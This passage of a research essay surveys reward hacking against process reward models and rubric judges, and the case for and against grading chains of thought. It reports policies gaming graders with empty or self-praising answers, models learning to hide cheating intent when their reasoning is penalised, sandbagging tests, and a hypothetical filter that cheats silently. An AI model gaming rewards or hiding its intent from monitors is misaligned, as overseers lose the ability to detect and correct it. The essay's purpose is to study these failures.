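Real corrections can fall well short of simulated ones. In Bogani and colleagues' bird study, perfect corrections would have brought the model to 100%, but people who could edit its concepts reached 83%. Their editing rates may explain the gap. Suppose one of an email's six labels is wrong. At the observed rates, a reader corrects it 22% of the time but also changes an average of $5 \times 0.09 = 0.45$ correct labels, introducing about two errors for every one they fix. For birds, corrections slightly outnumber new errors, 0.33 to 0.25. These figures are probably too pessimistic,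 because the instructions invited people to experiment and language models had supplied the email reference labels. A realistic simulation should still include missing and wrong corrections.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide when to ask a person for a label. Their objective counts each wrong label as a cost of 1, whoever supplied it, and adds a cost $\lambda$ for every question. On average, asking is therefore worthwhile only if

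$$P(\text{model wrong}) > P(\text{person wrong}) + \lambda .$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the model should consult a person who is never wrong whenever its chance of error is above 5%. If the person is wrong 20% of the time, the model should consult them only when its chance of error is above 25%. A system designed for people who are never wrong would therefore ask real people too often and replace many of its correct labels with wrong ones.

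Pugnana and colleagues tested the method with simulated people who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. To use it with a real overseer, developers would first need a record of that person's labels on cases with known answers, so that the model could learn where the person is reliable.

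## What happens when a model is trained to score well on its intermediate labels?

When a person marks a label wrongly, the mistake affects only that case, unless developers use the marks as a reward. Then it spreads to other cases, because training moves the policy towards whatever was rewarded. In several experiments from 2026, scores on steps or criteria kept rising long after the answers had stopped improving.

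### Wrong marks and missing labels

Training can exploit two faults in the email filter's reward. The first is a marking error, such as crediting "time pressure" whenever the grader finds the word "urgent". The second is an omission, such as a list with no label for infected attachments. Even if the grader marks the three listed labels perfectly, the filter loses no reward by ignoring attachments, and it earns more if that leaves more capacity for the listed labels.

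Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses the term "proxy error" for both faults, but they need different repairs. Let the true value of an output be a weighted sum of $L$ qualities $q_i$, of which the list covers the first $K$, and let $\hat{q}_i$ be the grader's mark for quality $i$. The gap between the true objective and the proxy is then

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\sum_{i \le K} w_i\,(q_i - \hat{q}_i)}_{\text{marking errors}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > K} w_i\, q_i}_{\text{omissions}} .$$

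A better grader shrinks the first sum and does nothing to the second.

A PRM's marking errors can be crude. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) show a PRM giving 0.973 out of 1 to a step that required $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies. They attribute this to labellers' tendency to approve steps with certain stylistic features, such as familiar phrases or a certain length. A PRM trained on those labels can learn to detect the style instead of the logic. They studied the use of PRMs to choose among solutions, so the error occurred even though the policy had not learned to produce such steps.

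### Why effort leaves whatever is not on the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a proxy omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the system maximises a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of them. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up limited resources.

Their example is a system that ranks posts on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take considerable effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and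 7 each of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Each listed attribute | Each unlisted attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system makes the site better, because the neglected attributes are easy to improve. After the midpoint, each gain in the proxy does more harm than good. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy but removes 2 units of diversity and well-being, and the proxy doesn't show when to stop.

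Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The minimum here is zero, so the damage is limited. Their second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, whichever attributes the proxy includes, the system eventually drives true value below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

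The theorems assume that the system fully optimises the proxy. Real training runs stop before that point, and many also penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of the paper was favourable but included a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

A milder version allows the system to care about the omitted qualities to some extent. In Wang and Huang (2026), *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, a quality worth $w_i$ to the designer, with weight $r_i$ in the score, affects the system's behaviour with weight

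$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the quality is on the list} \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it is not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives behaviour. Suppose two qualities matter equally, only one is on the list, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and all weights equal to 1, the system spends 80% of its effort on the listed quality instead of 50%, but the total value is only 5% below the best possible. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the unlisted quality gets almost no effort and the loss approaches 29%. So an omission always distorts effort in this model, but the harm can be small.

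Rewarding one quality can also partly protect another. Wang and Huang note, for example, that careful reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence. Researchers therefore need to measure how much a real policy loses when its reward omits some qualities.

### High scores from process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. The only reward was a PRM's score. They checked the final answers separately and repeated the experiment with a second PRM.

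The first PRM, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. Its estimate after the last step served as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The PRM was clearly overestimating the chance of success, since correct estimates would have stayed close to the accuracy.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned by having its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the PRM scored only the mathematics, the rewording should not change the scores.

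| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the untrained policy | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording lowered it by 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the rest to content. But content that still scores well after rewording can be wrong, and they describe the trained policy's reasoning as elaborate but flawed.

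Before this training, the researchers had tested a larger version of the same PRM on ordinary solutions, and rewording lowered its scores by only 0.02 on average. The two versions may differ, but the contrast suggests that a grader can look insensitive to style until a policy trains against it. A separate concern is that the larger PRM's score fell by only 0.15 on average when the researchers inserted an unjustified assumption into a solution.

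The second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues present this as another weakness of PRMs, but it is a different fault from the first. The sentence contains no mistake, so a grader that looks for mistakes is right to pass it. The reward has no label for making progress or giving an answer.

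The way the scores are combined makes this worse. If the reward is the lowest step score, an extra step can lower it but never raise it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as a process reward, and summing it over the steps has the same drawback. Three useful steps at 0.9 each then get $3 \ln 0.9 = -0.32$, while one empty sentence at 0.99 gets $-0.01$. Summing the probabilities themselves instead rewards padding.

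These results come from a small policy and a small set of problems, nearly all too hard for it. There was almost no correct reasoning for training to reinforce, so exploiting the PRM was the only easy way to improve the score. A stronger policy on easier problems might learn something useful before exploiting the PRM. Training on the steps made the reasoning sounder where a program could check them, as in the chess experiments.

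### When the judge credits what is not there

Rubrics extend this kind of training to questions that have no single right answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A judge decides whether each criterion is met ($c_k = 1$) or not ($c_k = 0$), and the reward is

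$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, c_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - c_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|} .$$

Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and an answer earns their points by avoiding them. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches has three criteria:

- The answer names a sudden, severe headache as a warning sign and advises emergency care (weight 5).
- It lists at least three common causes (weight 3).
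- It recommends antibiotics (weight −2).

An answer that lists four causes and mentions neither antibiotics nor warning signs earns a reward of $(3 + 2)/10 = 0.5$. If the judge wrongly credits the first criterion, the reward doubles to 1.

Mahmoud and colleagues used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

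$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous check, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
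|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no rising trend | 19–28%, no rising trend |

According to the panel, most of the additional credit the weak judge was giving the policy by the end of training was for things that were not there. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

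A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean more gaming. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 6 points' worth of criteria in every interval, while genuine new credits fall from 10 points to 3 as the policy has less left to learn. The rate rises from 38% to 67% with no increase in wrong credits. A growing gap between two judges' scores is better evidence because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias in either judge can't create one. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a gap in the medical run with the weak judge, where the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

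The policy had the ability to score well here, which it lacked in the mathematics experiment. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when the researchers put the criteria in its instructions. This was about twice the best score from training with the weak judge without the criteria in the instructions.

The 15–28% figure for the strong judge may overstate its errors. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so the panel won't always be right when the two disagree.

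### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits, had GPT-5.4 describe why each one happened, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The criterion about sudden headaches can illustrate all three groups.

In 36% of cases, the judge credited a whole criterion when the answer met only part of it, for example by naming the warning sign but not advising emergency care. In 35%, it treated something implied as stated, for example by inferring that advice from a remark that some headaches are serious. In 29%, it matched too loosely, and might credit an answer for discussing headaches and doctors in general.

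The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same and changed little during training. Many of the partial credits involve criteria that join two requirements with "and", and designers could split those criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately planted a weakness in a judge, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues could not control which weaknesses their judges had. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a special format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In those six, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score fell or levelled off.

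The policy found some bonuses much sooner than others. When a rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, ordinary training made it more common, and the policy soon began to exploit it. Gaming began at step 68 for blessings in answers to medical questions, but only at step 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The researchers suspect that in the two runs without gaming, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover before training ended.

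A policy that learned to exploit the bonus could end up worse than the untrained model. On a medical benchmark, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other two policies that learned to exploit a bonus in medicine scored slightly higher than the untrained model, so exploiting a bonus doesn't always erase all the gains from training.

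### Right marks, worse answers

Even with a strong judge, training can worsen qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The panel's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show which qualities got worse.

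| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded what an answer contained. In a sample of 500 questions with about 26 criteria each, 90.2% of the weight was on the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't realistically list every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

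During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13 points out of 100 to the score. The share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Under this reward, the expected gain from adding another paragraph of relevant facts is nearly always larger than the expected loss from a possible error.

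The longer answers contained more false claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). So errors seem to have increased mainly because the answers made more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that they did not test a rubric with different weights.

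The judges without rubrics also had a built-in preference, because they were instructed to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who wanted thorough coverage might have preferred the trained model more often. The loss was smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, where the overall rating fell by 0.24.

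Comparing the two training judges gives a rough idea of how much each fault matters. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. Better marking therefore removed more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science, which suggests that wrong marks did more damage than missing labels. Each setting had only one training run, so these shares could be quite different in another run.

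### Do more labels give a policy more to exploit?

Outcome rewards have the same problems. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks with no special safeguards exploited the grader 49.8% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training. Learned reward models that give a whole answer one score are also vulnerable. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that optimising such a score beyond a certain point lowers quality as measured by a better reward model.

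Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training runs on one or a few processors, gives evidence for and against rewards with several parts. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and Verma blames a reward that simply added up several parts. But a search agent's training collapsed when the reward measured only how closely its answers matched the right ones, and didn't collapse when the reward had several parts.

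Training on many labels makes some gaming more likely but makes it less likely to ruin the training, because there are more labels to game and each counts for less of the reward. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of finding a way to game any given label. With 20 equally weighted labels and independent chances, it has an 88% chance of being able to game at least one, but on average it can game only 10% of the reward. With one overall score, it has a 10% chance of being able to game the whole reward, so the average is also 10%.

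This protection disappears if one trick works on many criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that some tricks do, because the same three mistakes recurred across judges and subjects. A judge that matches too loosely could give one vague paragraph on the right topic credit for several criteria.

A longer list of criteria should help with omissions, since it leaves fewer qualities unrewarded, but the medical rubrics had about 26 criteria per question and still gave little weight to the qualities that got worse. The reward's effect depends on which qualities raise or lower it, and a single overall score from a perceptive judge could in principle respond to all of them. Wang and Huang argue instead that a single score is the worst case, because it gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But a rubric reward is also a single number once the criteria are weighted and summed.

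Wang and Huang also argue that lists will cover a shrinking share of the qualities that need checking as AI systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools create at least 210. Their proof that this share shrinks towards zero assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

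If a program can check the final answer exactly, as in much of mathematics, a learned grader of steps adds something the policy can exploit. DeepSeek's team gave this as one reason for abandoning PRMs. If no such check exists, the alternative to a rubric is usually one overall score from a similar judge, which a policy can game too. None of these experiments trained the same policy once on separate labels and once on an overall score, so they don't show which is safer when there is no exact check.

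### Failures that someone can see

Labels can still help an overseer when training on them goes wrong. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The developers measured the system's precision at identifying defects separately, and it had not changed. Averaging the two into one score would have made the change look like a large improvement.

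Mahmoud and colleagues also relied on separate marks for their diagnosis. The judges had to explain each decision, so the researchers could see which requirements the training judge had failed to enforce. With two overall scores, they could have seen that the judges disagreed, but not on which requirements.

Some failures are obvious without any such analysis. The policy that produced only an opening sentence earned a perfect reward, but anyone who read one of its answers would have stopped the training. The policy trained on the Skywork PRM was harder to catch, because its solutions looked like serious mathematics and a reader would have had to work through them to find the mistakes. The first failure is clearly better for an overseer, provided that someone reads the answers before anyone relies on them.

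Reading answers one at a time is often not enough to detect gaming. In tests by Wang and colleagues, automatic monitors that examined each training step in isolation missed the gaming in three of the six runs. AI agents that could compare early answers with later ones detected it in all six, though some badly misjudged when it began. A single answer that praises itself may look harmless, and the problem is visible only when such praise becomes more common as the reward rises.

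A visible failure also stays useful only while the model has no incentive to hide it. If developers penalize the failures that readers notice, the model may stop failing, or it may learn to fail in ways that readers don't notice. That risk is particularly serious when developers grade the model's private reasoning.

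## Should a model's chain of thought be graded or only read?

The solutions a PRM grades are finished work, but a reasoning model's chain of thought is more like scratch paper. If developers leave it ungraded, the reward depends only on the output that follows.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect ungraded reasoning to be informative. Nothing in the reasoning can lower the reward, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing down a plan that a reader would object to. Training also favours chains of thought that lead to high-scoring answers, so the chain of thought should contain reasoning that helps produce the answer. Grading the chain of thought weakens both reasons, because the model can then earn reward by writing reasoning that looks good.

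Developers reward the email filter for a low number of customer complaints. Just before it lets a fraudulent message through, its chain of thought might include the line "the customer won't notice this charge, so there will be no complaint". Someone who reads that line can fix the reward. The developers could instead have a grader deduct 0.5 whenever such a line appears.

| What the filter does | Reward |
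|---|---|
| Filters honestly | 0.8 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan, if it doesn't need to | 1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan, if it works badly that way | 0.6 |

The deduction makes honest filtering earn more reward than open cheating. But if the filter can pick out unnoticed frauds without writing about them, silent cheating earns the most, and training will favour it. Honesty earns the most, as the developers wanted, if the filter needs the written plan to cheat well. So the risk depends a good deal on how much a model can work out without writing it down.

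### The case for leaving it ungraded

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating stopped some of the cheating but taught the model to hide its intent when it did cheat. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on their most capable models' reasoning. If the raw reasoning is unfit to show to users, a separate model can summarise or clean it up.

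Developers can act on what they read in a chain of thought without grading it. During one training run at OpenAI, the model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and staff patched the bugs that made them possible. Patching a bug removes the reward for cheating, while penalising the thought leaves that reward in place and also rewards the model for leaving the cheating out of its chain of thought.

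*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several companies and institutes, makes a broader argument. It describes reading a model's reasoning as imperfect but promising, and recommends that developers consider how their training decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile. OpenAI's current policy is consistent with this recommendation. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on chains of thought, which leaves some room for lighter pressure. It also says it will report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability matters to its safety strategy.

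### The case for some shaping

OpenAI's 2025 experiments give some support to light shaping, which OpenAI found could make models both more capable and better aligned. The company still advised extreme caution because it is hard to tell in practice when a model has started to hide its intent.

Training a model to write a legible chain of thought seems less dangerous than penalising it for bad thoughts. As Guan and colleagues point out, a monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing from the text, or because it is there but the monitor can't understand it. A grader that rewards only clear language addresses the second problem and gives the model no direct reason to leave out a plan to cheat. But a grader may not judge clarity separately from content. It might mark a passage as less clear because of what the passage reveals, much as an overall impression can affect the marks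 on every criterion of a rubric.

A developer can also shape reasoning without grading it, by first training the model to imitate chains of thought that discuss a written specification of how it should behave, then using reinforcement learning to reward only its answers. This may help the model take the specification into account, but it may also teach the model to mention rules as a matter of style, so a reader couldn't assume that a rule affected the answer just because the chain of thought mentions it.

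Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to a general ban on grading chains of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they propose rewarding chains of thought for being informative. Training maximises $I(O; Z \mid X)$, where $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought and $O$ the output. This quantity measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the output to someone who already knows the prompt. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one.

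A monitor usually cares about one property of the output, such as whether it cheats. Call this property $Y$. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), splits the objective into two parts:

$$I(O; Z \mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y; Z \mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(O; Z \mid X, Y)}_{\text{about everything else}} .$$

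Training can increase the mutual information between a chain of thought and the output without revealing more about the property being monitored. Suppose a coding model cheats half the time and independently picks one of eight equally common layouts for its code. A chain of thought that reveals only whether it will cheat scores 1 bit, while one that reveals only the layout scores 3 bits. The ideal text reveals both and scores 4 bits, but training may stop before the model learns to write it. The paper acknowledges that improvement isn't guaranteed for any particular property. If training only adds information about the output, monitorability can't get worse, but the paper doesn't claim that training always works this way. In its experiments, higher mutual information generally went with more accurate monitors.

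Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains of thought had become less useful. One had been trained to shorten its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The method recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models that had not been degraded. These results are a good argument against treating every reward on a chain of thought as equally harmful. But a model that researchers have damaged in a known way is an easier case than a deployed model that has learned to hide something nobody knows about.

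### How to measure monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while multiplying large numbers. The chain of thought leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that knows basic arithmetic can still follow it.

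OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and they use three kinds of test.

Intervention tests change something in the model's situation and ask whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the behaviour. For example, a tester adds a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C. If $p_0$ is the share of attempts that answer C without the hint and $p_1$ the share with it, the effect of the hint is

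$$\text{TE} = p_1 - p_0 .$$

Suppose the hint raises the share of C answers from 20% to 80%. The effect is 0.6, so the hint accounts for at least $0.6/0.8 = 75\%$ of the C answers given with the hint. We can't tell which ones, because some attempts would have ended in C anyway.

Process tests use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took. One weakness is that a model may find a valid route the experts missed.

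Outcome-property tests use behaviour that testers can check from the result, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict from the reasoning whether the model cheated. This test is the closest of the three to what an overseer wants to know, but it depends on a reliable check for cheating. If the testers believe a task is impossible and the model solves it honestly, they will count the solution as a cheat.

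The suite's main score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of true cases flagged} \times \text{share of other cases not flagged}.$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and flags 20% of honest attempts scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, while one that flags everything scores $1 \times 0 = 0$.

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, a monitor that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Asking the models follow-up questions also helped, mostly because of what they wrote in their reasoning about the question rather than in their answers. The results were much worse on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

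A smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which rose in the early steps. OpenAI warns that two runs can't rule out a decline at larger scales.

The score can also drop for reasons unrelated to hiding. In one test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and that the test counted ordinary mistakes as deliberate. They now use 60% of the attempts at each problem to decide whether the intervention had a real effect, and calculate the score from the other 40%. With this correction, too few valid problems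 remained to report results from late in training.

### Graders that saw too much

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought they were not supposed to see. OpenAI discovered its case after building a system to detect this kind of exposure and scanning past training runs. Its graders, language models whose scores fed into the reward, had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories (complete attempts at a task, including the reasoning). Redwood saw a draft of the report, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

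OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied pressure to chains of thought, and the properties it tracked didn't change with various amounts of reinforcement learning. All but one of those experiments affected more samples than the accident did in any released model.

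Redwood Research calls the first two findings "moderately strong" evidence that the accident did no important damage. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The evidence rules out a large effect, but a small effect repeated over a very large training run could still matter.

In one scenario from the review, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all trajectories, or about 1 in 67,000 (the review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that this was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed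 this or other worrying statements at about 3%.

Even then, the chain of thought would probably reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would have to plan it. But overseers would lose evidence of bad goals the model hasn't yet acted on. OpenAI's experiments on deliberate pressure are less reassuring about this evidence because they tracked other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and training may change some properties faster than others.

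Anthropic's exposure was larger. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning while its policy on doing so was unclear.

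Redwood Research argues that the larger error should have been easy to catch. Inspecting the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would have revealed an 8% exposure with probability $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. The post also proposes a more sensitive check, which is to change only the chain of thought in many samples and see whether the reward changes.

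The post says the exposure significantly reduces confidence in the models' reasoning traces, but notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on them. The post also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought out of training, but OpenAI's later disclosure showed that this praise was too generous. No further case of accidental grading seems to have become public between August and early December 2026.

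### From an accident to a policy

These accidents say little about what would happen if a developer graded chains of thought deliberately throughout training. At OpenAI, a small share of trajectories reached the affected grader, and the reasoning barely moved its scores, if at all. Redwood Research's reviewer could not rule out that seeing the reasoning changed about 1% of the grader's scores. On that assumption, reasoning affected the reward in at most

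$$0.015 \times 0.01 = 0.00015$$

of the trajectories, or 0.015%. If a deliberate policy let the reasoning decide every score, the pressure would be more than 6,000 times as great, assuming that pressure simply adds up. Nobody knows whether it does. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this assumption, but the damage could also begin suddenly, once a model discovers that leaving something out pays.

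The OpenAI case shows that a brief, weak exposure need not ruin a chain of thought, and that developers don't have to discard a model whenever they discover such an exposure. It is also limited evidence that a grader that happens to see reasoning may mostly ignore it. It can't show that a grader instructed to judge the reasoning would be harmless, and OpenAI's 2025 finding is direct evidence that such a grader can teach a model to hide its intent. The absence of a measured effect in Anthropic's case would mean even less unless we knew how much the exposed reasoning changed the reward.

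Training can affect a model's chain of thought even if developers ban grading it. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding answers can also change how a model writes its chain of thought. Redwood Research suspects that this second effect, rather than the accidental grading, is the main reason Anthropic's models seem to put less of their reasoning into their chains of thought than OpenAI's do. Its explanation is that Anthropic's models don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so what they learn about one carries over to the other.

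### Reading gets harder anyway

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated current models' lack of control as reassuring, since a model that can't control what it writes will find it hard to keep a plan out of the text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that better text prediction in the base model and some changes in architecture let models do more without visible reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

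In September, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that outside safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release testing of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are both now discussing how to move beyond reading chains of thought.

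These trends make an ungraded chain of thought less protective, because a model can leave out reasoning it doesn't need to write. They also make grading riskier. In the email example, a filter that needed its written plan earned only 0.6 by cheating silently, so the deduction made it honest. As the filter gets better at working without the text, the reward for cheating silently rises towards 1. Once that reward passes 0.8, the same deduction teaches the filter to cheat without writing its plan down.

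## Which designs make intermediate labels harder to game?

Developers who reward intermediate labels can change how they turn the labels into reward, which labels they use, or how far ahead training counts rewards. A program that checks steps exactly, as in the chess experiments, leaves a model few grading errors to exploit. Most tasks have only a learned grader, which can credit things that aren't there and can't reward a quality that no label covers, and no design so far fixes both problems.

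### Changing how step scores add up

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. If a PRM's scores are mostly positive, extra steps usually add to the total, so a model can raise its reward by padding its solution. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan et al., 2023) found early on that the rule for combining step scores made a large difference. Training on PRM rewards improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics but reduced it on the harder MATH problems.

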